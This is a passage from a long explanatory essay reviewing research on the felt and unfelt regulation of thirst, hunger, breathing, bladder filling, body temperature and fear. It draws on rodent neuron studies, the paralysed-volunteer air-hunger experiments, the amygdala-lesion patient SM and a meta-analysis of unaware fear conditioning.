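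Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers count as the beginning of thirst. Fitting a line finds the point where ratings start to climb, whereas 294 may be closer to the point where people want a drink. Hughes and colleagues found that studies reporting a single value consistently put the threshold higher than studies that fitted a line. Equipment also affects the measured threshold. One outlying trial put it at 261 in young volunteers, but used a type of instrument that tends to give low readings. The trial also asked people about the dryness of their mouths, which may have raised their thirst ratings. Thresholds vary much less within a person than between trials. When eight people repeated the infusion six months later, their thresholds had barely changed.

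The pooled figures make it unlikely that thirst is only a late warning. Thirst, which is felt, and vasopressin release, which is not, seem to start at about the same concentration and then increase together. Their effects differ more clearly, since vasopressin can only slow further water loss, and replacing the lost water requires drinking.

People also get thirsty when there is no measurable deficit. In *Body fluid changes, thirst and drinking in man* (1984), five young men gave blood samples every hour of a normal working day, and again whenever they felt thirsty. When they were thirsty, their mouths felt drier and water seemed more pleasant, but their blood samples showed no change. The sample is very small, though the result fits the common habit of drinking with meals.

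### Relief before repair

Drinking relieves thirst well before the water has diluted the blood. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, found a likely reason by recording from neurons in the subfornical organs of mice. A night without water made these neurons very active. Their activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped substantially within a minute, although the blood was unchanged even after five minutes. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to its baseline. Silencing the neurons with light stopped thirsty mice from drinking, and they started drinking again about two minutes after the researchers turned the light off.

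The researchers then tested what was quieting the neurons. Neither seeing water nor licking an empty bottle had any effect. Drinking salt water quieted them at first, but the effect reversed after about a minute, presumably once sensors in the oesophagus or stomach had detected the salt. Touching the inside of the mouth with cold metal also quieted them, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst in people. Eating activated the neurons before the food had made the blood more concentrated.

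Hughes and colleagues report that drinking suppresses vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, before the blood changes. Thirst is also anticipatory, so anticipation can't explain why people feel thirst but not the hormonal response.

### Hunger and the empty stomach

The oldest experimental theory of hunger traced it to the stomach. In 1912 the physiologist Walter Cannon and his student Arthur Washburn tested the theory on Washburn. Washburn swallowed a balloon that registered his stomach's movements, then pressed a key whenever he felt hungry. According to Triton College's *Module 34*, his stomach was contracting whenever he reported hunger.

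This method could time the feeling of hunger against the contractions, but it could not show whether either caused the other. Anton Carlson, another early physiologist of hunger, set out three possibilities in *Origin Of The Hunger Sensation*: the contractions might cause the hunger, a hungry state of the brain might cause the contractions, or neither might cause the other.

Stomach contractions produce the pangs that come before a meal, but later evidence showed that they are not the only source of the desire to eat. According to Live Science's *What Causes Hunger Pangs?*, people still crave food when their stomachs are not contracting, and even after surgeons have removed the stomach. Fullness likewise depends on more than the stretching of the stomach.

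The stomach is the main source of ghrelin, a hormone that rises before meals and increases appetite. If people remain hungry after losing their stomach, ghrelin cannot be the only cause of hunger either.

### The neurons that drive eating

Much modern research concerns a small group of cells at the base of the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after the agouti-related peptide they produce. Ghrelin excites them. Leptin, a hormone from fat cells, inhibits them, so they become more active as the body's fat stores shrink. They also respond to low glucose. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice stop eating and starve if researchers destroy these neurons, but that destroying them in newborn mice has little effect on feeding, evidently because the developing brain can compensate for their loss.

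Fokas and Logothetis describe two results of AgRP activity. First, the sympathetic nerves become less active and brown fat produces less heat, which saves energy without the person noticing. Second, the person feels hungry. Researchers have traced part of the pathway to hunger, through the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. Fokas and Logothetis suppose that the conscious stage involves the insula, but it is doubtful that hunger depends on it, since the patient who lost both insulae kept his bodily feelings.

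In recordings from awake mice, the sight or smell of food quieted AgRP neurons within seconds, often before the first bite. This contradicted the original idea that the neurons keep firing until food has restored the body's hormones to their usual levels. It also made it hard to see how the neurons could drive eating.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, found that the effect of these neurons outlasts their firing. They used light to activate the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned the light off and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as after a night without food. Even one minute of activation raised their intake from 0.14 g to 0.34 g, and the effect reached its maximum at about 30 minutes. Activating thirst neurons made mice drink at once, but unlike with hunger neurons,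 an hour of activation beforehand did not increase later intake. Hunger can therefore persist for some time after the neurons that started it stop firing, while thirst seems to depend on continuing activity.

### Is hunger unpleasant for a mouse?

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley et al., 2015) reports that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, and learned to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibition of those neurons. Mice also learned to avoid whatever accompanied activation of their thirst neurons. Betley and colleagues concluded that both kinds of neuron produce an unpleasant signal, and that animals learn to seek the things that reduce it.

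Chen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their experiments, AgRP activity made food more rewarding and was itself positively reinforcing, meaning that mice came to prefer whatever accompanied it. The two results may be compatible, since hunger could be unpleasant when there is nothing to eat and still make eating more enjoyable, as it does for people. There is less disagreement about thirst. A later mouse study, *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, supports Betley and colleagues' conclusion that animals drink to end an unwanted state.

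All of these experiments measure behaviour. Valence here means that a mouse approaches or avoids something, although the word ordinarily means how good or bad a feeling is. Such behaviour is reasonable evidence of a feeling in an animal whose brain resembles ours, but not a measurement of it. Fokas and Logothetis go further than the evidence when they call the activity of these neurons necessary and sufficient for hunger and thirst. Activating AgRP neurons shows that they can drive eating and learning. Since the same neurons also control unfelt energy saving, we can't tell from their activity alone which of its effects the animal feels.

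### Learning from nutrients that nobody tastes

Nutrients can change what an animal wants to eat even if it never tastes them. If experimenters infuse sugar into a rat's stomach whenever it drinks one flavour of water, and plain water whenever it drinks another, the rat comes to prefer the first flavour. Because the rat can't taste the sugar, the preference must come from signals that arise after the sugar reaches the stomach.

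Betley and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. Food quiets the AgRP neurons, and a flavour that regularly comes before this quieting becomes attractive. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* extends the idea to places. Something similar probably happens in people, who can grow fond of a filling food without feeling the calorie signal from their intestines that taught them to like it. Bypassing the tongue does not prove the whole process is unfelt, however, because a rat with sugar in its stomach might feel less hungry.

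### Glucose, hunger and mood

Changes in blood glucose might also affect mood directly, without being felt, or only by making people feel hungry. Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, tried to distinguish these possibilities outside the laboratory. Ninety healthy adults wore glucose sensors on their arms for four weeks. Up to twice a day, they rated on a phone how happy, sad, hungry and full they felt, which produced 4,299 sets of ratings.

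When people's glucose was higher by a typical amount, their mood was about one point better on a scale from −100 to 100. Once the researchers accounted for reported hunger, glucose was no longer significantly linked to mood. They concluded that glucose affects mood through the conscious sensing of hunger. People whose hunger ratings followed their glucose closely had steadier moods, but not better ones on average.

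The conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The estimated direct effect of glucose was small, but its margin of error ran from −0.7 to 1.4 points, so it could have been as large as the whole effect. People also rated their hunger and mood at the same time, and a bad mood might make someone notice their hunger more. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The study does show that hunger ratings predict mood better than glucose does.

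The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *How glucose control shapes the mind* (2025) describes another study that used glucose sensors, this time to look for links between glucose control and learning from rewards. It raises the possibility that metabolism alters how people respond to rewards and setbacks, which might help explain why type 2 diabetes and depression often occur together. Glucose could then influence mood without hunger, but the evidence so far is only correlational.

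### Memory and the second lunch

Reported hunger depends on memory as well as the state of the body. *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* describes an experiment with a soup bowl that researchers could secretly fill or drain during a meal. People saw either 300 ml or 500 ml of soup at the start, and ate either 300 ml or 500 ml. Immediately afterwards, their hunger depended on how much they had eaten. Two and three hours later, it depended on how much they had seen, and people who had seen the larger portion felt less hungry. Memory can also change how much people eat. *Cognitive Control of Eating* reviews experiments in which people ate fewer afternoon snacks after recalling that day's lunch, but recalling the previous day's lunch made no difference.

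Some evidence comes from patients with severe amnesia, such as Henry Molaison (H.M.), who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (Stevenson and Boutelle, 2024) reports that researchers asked him to rate himself before and after meals for six days, on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. He answered about 50 every time. When the researchers offered him a second main meal almost immediately after the first, he ate all of it except the salad, and his rating rose to 75. Several other patients with similar damage have also eaten repeated meals.

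The amnesic patient H.M. never complained of hunger, even when testing ran well past his mealtimes, and seems to have eaten because food was in front of him. His case doesn't quite fit the obvious explanation, that these patients forget they have eaten. *Mind over platter* takes this view, and holds that hunger persists in amnesia because patients cannot connect the sensations in their gut with a meal.

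Stevenson and Boutelle suggest that H.M. also no longer knew what his bodily sensations meant. In their account, children learn that a rumbling stomach or tiredness means food will be enjoyable, and that other sensations mean it will not. The brain needs the hippocampus and nearby regions to use this knowledge. Researchers at first blamed damage to H.M.'s amygdala, but *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet* points out that animals have trouble telling hunger from fullness after damage to the hippocampus alone.

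H.M.'s ratings don't show whether he felt no hunger or felt something he could not identify. He also rarely said he was tired, which suggests a wider difficulty with bodily states. But the rise to 75 shows that he could use the scale and that a strong enough signal still reached him.

A milder version of the problem may occur in healthy people. Stevenson and Boutelle describe an experiment in which 100 lean students ate either a breakfast high in sugar and saturated fat or a healthier one with about the same calories, for five days. Over that time, breakfast's effect on hunger and fullness ratings shrank in the first group relative to the second. The ratings cannot show which part of hunger had weakened, because a person who says "hungry" may be thinking of their stomach, the time of day or a particular food.

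## Breathing, bladder and body temperature: processes that are sometimes felt

People can go for hours without noticing their breathing, their bladder or how warm they are, until one of them suddenly becomes hard to ignore. One explanation is that people start to feel these processes when automatic correction fails. The evidence on thirst counts against this explanation, because thirst starts at about the same blood concentration as the hormonal response.

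Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, defend a subtler version. In their account, reflexes such as sweating meet predictable needs, and people feel only the needs they are uncertain of meeting. Their main example is an animal caught in a burning building. Its usual breathing no longer corrects its blood gases, because the air contains too much carbon dioxide. The animal feels suffocated, and it can tell whether its attempts to escape are working by whether that feeling grows or fades.

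### Two routes to the same muscle

Networks of neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, generate the rhythm of breathing. They signal motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the diaphragm contract so that the lungs fill. Chemoreceptors, cells that respond to the chemistry of the blood, adjust the rhythm mainly according to carbon dioxide. When carbon dioxide rises, the medulla drives the muscles harder, and the extra breathing removes the excess.

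The pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood depends on how fast the body makes the gas and how fast the lungs remove it:

P = 0.863 × C / V

P is the pressure in mmHg, C is the carbon dioxide produced in millilitres per minute, and V is the fresh air reaching the lungs' air sacs in litres per minute. For a resting adult, C might be 200 and V 4.3, which gives a pressure of 40 mmHg. If V fell by a fifth and stayed there, the pressure would rise to 50 mmHg.

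People can also breathe deliberately, for instance to speak, blow out a candle or slow their heart rate. *Feasibility of transcranial magnetic stimulation adjuvant therapy for chronic respiratory diseases* describes the voluntary route, which runs from the motor cortex and the supplementary motor area (a part of the frontal lobe that helps prepare movements) to the motor neurons in the spinal cord. The automatic and voluntary routes meet at these neurons, which drive the breathing muscles.

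Brain damage can remove voluntary control of breathing but spare automatic control. Heywood (1996), in *Control of Breathing in Man*, describes a patient with locked-in syndrome, whose damaged brainstem no longer carried voluntary commands to the body. The patient could not take or hold a breath at will, but breathing continued, as regular as other people's in deep sleep, and kept carbon dioxide at a normal 39–40 mmHg. When a ventilator lowered the patient's carbon dioxide by just 1 mmHg and was then disconnected, breathing stopped until the level had recovered. Healthy people rarely stop breathing like this while awake, so the cortex probably helps to keep them breathing.

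At a carbon dioxide pressure of 49–50 mmHg, the patient felt "hunger for air", although the patient could not take a voluntary breath. The medulla had been adjusting the patient's breathing from about 40 mmHg upwards. The automatic response therefore worked alone over a range of about 10 mmHg before the patient reported any feeling, which is the sort of gap the failure explanation predicts.

### Air hunger in paralysed volunteers

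Air hunger is the urge to breathe that builds up while someone holds their breath. The textbook chapter *Dyspnea* distinguishes it from the effort of breathing, which a jogger may notice without minding, and from the tightness of asthma. Physiologists used to think that air hunger came from the breathing muscles when they failed to produce the breath the brain had commanded. As evidence, they pointed out that people paralysed with curare could tolerate long pauses in breathing.

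Banzett, Lansing and colleagues tested the idea by completely paralysing four healthy volunteers without sedating them (*Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, 1990). A ventilator supplied oxygen-rich gas at a fixed rate and volume, so a lack of oxygen could not explain any discomfort. The researchers secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas, and the volunteers rated their air hunger every 45 seconds. They felt little or none at a median carbon dioxide pressure of 35 mmHg, but all four reported severe air hunger at 44 mmHg. They had given the same ratings at almost the same pressures before the paralysis, and they said afterwards that the sensation was like holding their breath.

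Physiologists in Australia also paralysed one another and got the same result. They inflated a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the hand, so the volunteer could signal with a finger for the first 20–30 minutes. Few people took part in either experiment, but the effect was large and each volunteer served as their own comparison. Air hunger therefore does not require the breathing muscles to contract. It might still depend on the commands to those muscles, because the drug does not stop the medulla from sending them.

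The paralysed volunteers felt severe air hunger at a pressure lower than any at which Heywood's patient reported it. Comparing ratings across such different people is risky, but the ventilator may explain some of the difference. Heywood's patient could breathe more as carbon dioxide rose, whereas the volunteers received the same breath every time. Banzett, Lansing and Binks (2021), in *Air hunger*, report that expanding the lungs reduces the sensation, and that the standard way to produce it is to increase the drive to breathe while restricting breathing. Air hunger therefore seems to depend on how far actual breathing falls short of the level the medulla is signalling for.

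The first big breath after holding one's breath brings great relief before carbon dioxide has returned to normal, just as drinking relieves thirst before the body's water balance is restored. *Dyspnea* attributes the relief to stretch receptors in the lungs. Inhaling furosemide, a drug that makes those receptors more sensitive, also appears to reduce air hunger.

Air hunger can also change while carbon dioxide stays the same. In *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness*, people felt more air hunger when they breathed through a face mask than through a mouthpiece. Brain scans showed differences in the cingulate cortex, insula, amygdala, hypothalamus and midbrain. This comes closer to an ideal contrast than most experiments on bodily feelings, because the chemical signal was constant. But a mask also covers more of the face, which could explain some of the brain differences.

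### People who do not respond to carbon dioxide

In congenital central hypoventilation syndrome (CCHS), a rare genetic disorder, the medulla does not respond normally to carbon dioxide. Most people with CCHS breathe almost normally while awake but need a ventilator when they sleep.

Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, studied five patients aged 8–17. They felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or when they held their breath, which they could do for much longer than other children their age. Yet all three who exercised hard felt something like shortness of breath. Exercise increased their breathing nearly as much as it did in healthy children.

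Shea and colleagues offered two explanations. Air hunger might come from chemoreceptor signals that reach the forebrain without passing through the medulla's breathing networks. The breathlessness of exercise would then have to come from another source, such as signals from the limbs. Alternatively, both sensations might come from a copy of the medulla's commands to the breathing muscles. In CCHS, carbon dioxide does not increase those commands but exercise does, so patients would feel breathless only during exercise.

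A later observation supports the explanation based on copied commands. Harper, Macey and colleagues (2005) note in *Hypercapnic exposure in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome reveals CNS respiratory control mechanisms* that people with CCHS still wake up when their carbon dioxide is high, so their chemoreceptors probably work. If signals from these receptors were enough to produce air hunger, the patients should feel it. The argument is not conclusive, because the signals that wake a person might take a different path from those that would produce air hunger.

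More recent evidence suggests that some people with CCHS can feel breathless. *Dyspnea in young subjects with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome* (Bokov, Dudoignon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests on 30 young patients and found that 20 had symptoms while inhaling carbon dioxide. The patients with symptoms were younger than the others but did not respond more strongly to the gas. After a six-minute walk, 17 of the 30 reported breathlessness, usually mild, which was related to falling blood oxygen rather than to sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

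Carbon dioxide peaked at a median of 67 mmHg in the patients who had these symptoms and 72 mmHg in those who did not, far above the 44 mmHg that caused severe air hunger in the paralysed volunteers. Some of the discomfort may not have been air hunger, since inhaled carbon dioxide can cause headaches. The feeling caused by high carbon dioxide is evidently much weaker than normal in CCHS, but not always absent.

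Researchers can also use CCHS to test whether breathing becomes conscious when the cortex helps to control it. In *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing*, Tremoureux, Raux and colleagues (2014) looked for a slow electrical signal over the supplementary motor area just before each breath. At rest, all seven patients had the signal, but only one of eight healthy people did. When the healthy people had to breathe in against resistance, all eight had it.

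The older name for CCHS, Ondine's curse, comes from a tale of a man who has to remember to breathe. The name is misleading, because *Effect of mental activity on breathing in congenital central hypoventilation* (1993) found indirect evidence that patients do not have to take every breath deliberately. Their breathing increased during mental tasks instead of faltering.

Sharman, Gallea and colleagues (2014), in *The Cerebral Cost of Breathing*, studied a 29-year-old woman with the syndrome who used to switch on her ventilator for school exams because it helped her to concentrate. On a demanding test of mental addition, her total score was about the same with and without the ventilator, but her longest run of correct answers was 16 with it and 6 without it. Breathing for herself apparently used some of her attention, yet she reported no feeling of controlling her breaths. The study tested only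 one patient, and the difference in runs appeared only in a later analysis. If the finding is confirmed, the cortex can use mental capacity to control breathing without the person feeling that they are controlling it.

### The bladder from filling to urgency

The bladder fills slowly, and people usually notice the filling long before they need to urinate. Doctors measure these sensations by filling the bladder through a thin tube and asking the person what they feel. In *The normal pattern of perception of bladder filling during cystometry* (1998), 34 of 38 healthy volunteers had stable bladders and reported the same three sensations: filling, a desire to urinate and a strong desire to urinate. The other four had bladder contractions that accounted for some of what they felt.

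In one group of healthy volunteers, the first sensation of bladder filling came at 36% of the volume that produced a strong desire to urinate, and the first desire came at 64%. The table applies these proportions to someone who feels a strong desire at 450 ml, a fairly typical volume. The descriptions of the first three stages follow *Urodynamic Filling Sensations in Patients With a Spinal Cord Lesion* (Wyndaele and Rosier, 2022).

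| Stage | What the person feels | Volume in this example |
|---|---|---|
| First sensation | Awareness that the bladder is filling | 160 ml |
| First desire | A wish to urinate at the next convenient moment | 290 ml |
| Strong desire | A persistent wish, without fear of leaking | 450 ml |
| Urgency | A sudden, compelling need that is hard to put off | No fixed volume |

These volumes vary between people and between situations. In *Methods of assessing and recording bladder sensation*, patients with stress incontinence, who leak when they cough or exert themselves, recorded their first desire to urinate at 206 ml in diaries at home but at 325 ml during a hospital test. People with an overactive bladder feel every stage at smaller volumes than healthy people do. The stages may also partly result from how doctors ask about them. When healthy volunteers concentrated on their bladders the whole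 time, they felt the sensation grow continuously.

Signals from the stretching bladder wall travel up the spinal cord to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. This region can activate Barrington's nucleus, a group of cells lower in the brainstem, which makes the bladder contract and the sphincter relax. *Localisation of Bladder Incontinence Based on History and Examination* explains that healthy people depend entirely on this reflex only in early infancy. As the brain matures and children learn to use the toilet, higher brain regions take control.

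In a model that *Neurophysiology of Micturition* calls a speculative simplification, the medial prefrontal cortex assesses whether the moment is socially suitable for urinating, and delays or advances emptying through its influence on the periaqueductal grey. *The Aged Lower Urinary Tract* notes that people can keep the outer sphincter closed after the bladder has reached the pressure that would trigger the reflex, or relax it before then. A parent can therefore use the toilet before a long drive without an urgent need.

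The failure explanation does not fit the bladder well. The reflex still works as the bladder fills, and would empty it if nothing held the reflex back, but this might happen at an unsuitable time, such as during a meeting. The feeling also begins before an emergency, at about a third of the volume that produces a strong desire to urinate.

Solms and colleagues' emphasis on context explains this better. In their example, a lecturer feels the need to urinate only when the lecture ends and relief becomes possible, unless the need is acute enough to intrude earlier. The example is plausible, but it has the same weakness as that of the engrossed filmgoer, because the lecturer may have felt the pressure throughout without attending to it.

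### Discomfort before sweating and shivering

Body temperature is a clearer test of the failure explanation, because the responses occur in a different order from the one it predicts. Core temperature normally stays at about 36.5–37.5 °C. If a resting person gradually gets too warm, blood vessels in the skin widen and carry more heat to the surface, and they narrow if the person gets too cold. These adjustments go largely unnoticed and are enough to keep core temperature steady in a comfortable room.

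When they are not enough, a resting person usually feels uncomfortable and acts before sweating or shivering starts. Someone reading on a cool evening reaches for a blanket well before they start to shiver. Discomfort can come this early because it depends heavily on skin temperature, which changes before core temperature. Sweating and shivering depend more on core temperature.

Discomfort therefore starts after the automatic adjustment of the skin vessels has reached its limit but before sweating or shivering begins. Sweating uses up water and salt, and shivering burns fuel. Getting a blanket or moving into the shade uses very little of these, so it makes sense for discomfort to prompt such actions first. The failure explanation works only if the skin vessels reaching their limit counts as failure, even though the body can still sweat or shiver.

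Discomfort does not always come before sweating. During hard exercise the muscles heat the core directly, and a runner may be sweating before feeling unpleasantly hot. Discomfort also does not depend on body temperature alone. At the start of a fever, the brain works to raise the body to a higher temperature than usual, so a person whose core is already warmer than normal feels cold, shivers and wants more blankets.

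How pleasant a temperature feels depends on whether it would help return the body to its normal temperature. The physiologist Michel Cabanac asked people who were overheated or chilled to put a hand into water and rate how pleasant it felt. The same cool water felt pleasant to those who were too hot and unpleasant to those who were too cold.

### When acting early is useful

In all three processes, a person can do something that the automatic response alone cannot, and the timing matters. A swimmer has to reach the surface before taking a breath. Someone with a full bladder can wait until they find a toilet, and someone setting out on a winter walk does better to put on a coat at the door than to wait until they shiver.

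These feelings can occur even when the useful action is impossible. The paralysed volunteers felt severe air hunger although they could not move, and Heywood's locked-in patient felt air hunger too. If usefulness explains these feelings, the explanation must lie in what generally helped our ancestors or what a person has learned, rather than in a fresh calculation each time.

Deliberate and automatic actions are also related differently in each case. A voluntary breath uses the same muscles as an automatic one. With the bladder, people mostly use their control to hold back a reflex that would otherwise empty it. With temperature, they move or change their clothes, which glands and blood vessels cannot do. People can also tolerate different delays, from a minute or two without air to hours with a filling bladder.

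However, people do not always feel a problem that they could act to fix. A pilot in thin air can become confused and pass out with little air hunger, even with an oxygen mask within reach. Low oxygen does increase the drive to breathe, but the extra breathing clears carbon dioxide, which weakens the urge to breathe. At lower altitudes, people who are choking or under water build up carbon dioxide as they run short of oxygen, so a warning that depends mainly on carbon dioxide would nearly always have come in time.

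## Fear: the bodily reaction and the feeling

Fear usually begins with something outside the body, such as a car approaching too fast, whereas thirst, air hunger and feeling cold begin with a change inside it. The brain detects the threat, the body reacts, and the person feels afraid. Sometimes the feeling comes only after the reaction. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of people who jump away from a car and then feel fear. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the circuits that produce the reaction also produce the feeling.

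### From threat to reaction

Much of the work on threat concerns the amygdala, an almond-shaped group of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe. Signals from the eyes and ears reach its basolateral part through the thalamus and the cortex, then pass to the central amygdala, which projects to the hypothalamus and the brainstem. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* describes another path, in which the medial amygdala relays smells to the parts of the hypothalamus involved in defence.

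Different parts of the reaction depend on different outputs of the amygdala. In 1988 the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock after a tone, until the tone alone made them freeze and raised their blood pressure. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus reduced only the rise in blood pressure, while damage to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that also helps control the bladder, reduced only the freezing.

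In the cortex, sensory areas also help to identify the threat, and the medial prefrontal cortex can restrain the amygdala when a danger has passed. *The risks of unconcern* quotes LeDoux's description of the circuit as a "survival circuit" that, besides triggering reflexes, arouses the brain, focuses attention and promotes learning.

In people, researchers usually measure the reaction by heart rate, by how hard someone blinks at a sudden noise, or by skin conductance, which rises as the palms sweat. They have to ask people about the feeling.

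### LeDoux and Panksepp

In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) argues that the circuits that make a rat freeze or raise its heart rate work without consciousness, while other circuits produce the feeling of fear in parallel. The rat may well feel something, but its freezing is not evidence that it does.

LeDoux divides consciousness into three kinds, which he takes from the memory researcher Endel Tulving. Each has its own type of memory and, LeDoux suggests, its own region of cortex. The examples of fear in the table are illustrations.

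| Kind | What the person is aware of | Related memory | Proposed region | Possible example in fear | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | The present moment, without explicit content | Procedural (skills, habits and conditioning) | Medial cortex | Unease with no clear object | All mammals |
| Noetic | Facts and objects | Semantic (facts and concepts) | Lateral prefrontal cortex | "That is a snake" | Primates |
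| Autonoetic | Oneself, with a past and a future | Episodic (events) | Lateral frontal pole | "It could kill me" | Humans |

Anoetic consciousness comes closest to a raw feeling. LeDoux thinks it arises when the medial cortex represents the state of subcortical circuits a second time. His account is therefore a variant of higher-order theory, which holds that a state becomes conscious only if the brain represents it again at a higher level.

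The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that feeling fear requires no second representation. As LeDoux reports, Panksepp and the psychologist Marie Vandekerckhove considered primitive subcortical circuits sufficient for anoetic consciousness. Panksepp believed that all mammals share a fear system running through the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey, and that activity in this system is itself felt. Much of his evidence came from electrical stimulation of these regions, which makes animals freeze or flee and which they learn to switch off. Some patients have reported sudden terror when surgeons stimulated their periaqueductal grey. These reports are strong evidence that the region can start a feeling of fear, but the patients' working cortex may also have been necessary for the feeling.

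If LeDoux is right, a treatment could weaken the defensive reaction without changing the fear, whereas Panksepp's theory implies that calming the whole subcortical system should calm the feeling too. Losing the medial cortex should abolish even the rawest fear if LeDoux is right, but not if Panksepp is.

Each view's prediction is less clear for a threat too faint to notice. LeDoux would expect the person to sweat without feeling afraid. Panksepp could reply that the person felt a little fear but had no conscious access to it, and so could not report it. This reply is central to their disagreement, because LeDoux considers verbal report the best available measure of consciousness. LeDoux also rejects Merker's argument from the behaviour of children born without most of their cortex, because he thinks such responsiveness shows only that a creature is awake and reacting.

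LeDoux's account is also incomplete, because saying that the cortex represents fear a second time does not explain why the second representation is felt when the first is not. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of his book of the same name, notes that he does not think a mental model is enough for experience and asks what else is needed.

### Panic without an amygdala

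A woman known as SM has a rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, that destroyed much of her amygdala on both sides. She had felt no terror since adolescence. Researchers had shown her snakes, spiders and horror films, and taken her to a haunted house, without frightening her. She was not afraid even when someone held her up at knifepoint.

Neuroscience News' *Human Brain is Divided on Fear and Panic* describes a 2013 experiment in which Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested how SM and two other women with similar damage responded to a threat from inside the body. Each woman took one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can cause a brief but intense feeling of suffocation. All three women panicked, compared with only three of twelve healthy participants. The women gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described sensations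 they had never felt before.

The result surprised the researchers, because some of them had earlier found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and helps produce fear. They suggested that a healthy amygdala may restrain panic. If the six people who panicked had been a random selection of the fifteen participants, they would have included all three patients only about 4% of the time. This gives the suggestion some support, but the sample of patients is very small.

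Before the test, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their heart rates rose, but the patients showed no fear. The amygdala therefore seems important for anticipating danger, even though people can feel intense fear without it.

Carbon dioxide acts on the airways, the arteries and the brain itself, so it was unclear which signals had caused the panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues retested two of the women, identical twins aged 39. They injected isoproterenol, which makes the heart pound and acts mainly outside the brain. Some injections contained only salt water, and the twins did not know which.

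At the highest dose, four micrograms, both twins felt more anxious and afraid. One had a full panic attack and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. The other noticed palpitations and shaking but no breathlessness, and did not panic. Four of fifteen healthy women panicked at the same dose, and all fifteen felt breathless. Since only one twin panicked, the study gives little support to the idea that the amygdala restrains panic.

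In a second experiment, neither twin noticed any change in her heart or breathing at doses below two micrograms, whereas most healthy women noticed a change starting at half a microgram. The amygdala may therefore help people to detect bodily changes, although evidence from two patients with the same genes and the same damage is not enough to establish this.

These studies rule out the amygdala as the only source of felt fear. They do not show whether LeDoux or Panksepp is right, because the women had both a largely intact cortex and the rest of Panksepp's fear system. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* lists the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem among the regions that may produce the response to carbon dioxide.

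### Can people learn fear without knowing it?

If defensive circuits work without consciousness, they might also learn without it. In a typical experiment, volunteers see two pictures, and a mild electric shock follows one of them. After a few repetitions, only that picture makes their palms sweat. To keep volunteers from noticing the link, researchers flash each picture for a few hundredths of a second and cover it with a pattern, or distract the volunteers with another task.

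Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, found 41 such studies. Of these, 25 had concluded that people can learn fear without being aware of the link, at least under some conditions, and 16 had concluded that they cannot. Thirty reported enough data to calculate the size of the effect:

d = t / √n

Here d is the average difference between responses to the two pictures, divided by how much that difference varies between people. The number of participants is n, and t is the result of the statistical test. After a small correction, the average effect was 0.49, which psychologists consider medium. But the typical study had only 18 unaware participants, so an effect of 0.49 would give a t of about 2.1, roughly the threshold for statistical significance. Such a study would therefore miss a real effect of that strength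 about half the time, and studies that overestimated the effect by chance would be easier to publish.

Mertens and Engelhard found signs that this had happened. Small studies reported larger effects, and the significant results clustered too close to the significance threshold. Adding estimates for the studies that were probably missing reduced the average effect to 0.33, but they doubted that this correction was enough.

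Better studies were also less likely to find unaware learning. One common problem was the order of the pictures. Researchers usually avoid showing the same picture more than twice in a row, so a participant who senses the pattern can expect a shock at the right moment without identifying the picture. Of the 41 studies, 38 did not control for this. Another problem was deciding who counted as unaware. In one experiment, the researchers classified eight of ten participants as unaware, but only four would have qualified under a less strict test of awareness.

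Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there is no convincing evidence that people can learn fear in this way, though the effect may still exist under particular conditions. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) reports that sweating differed between the two pictures only in the 16 people who knew the link, while the startle reflex also differed in the 18 who did not. Across all the studies, though, Mertens and Engelhard found that other measures were not clearly better than sweating at detecting unconscious learning. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people learned unconsciously from coarse, blurry images within a few trials, but that the learning soon faded. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*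 (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people who had noticed the link with 31 who had not, and found that awareness affected the brain's responses.

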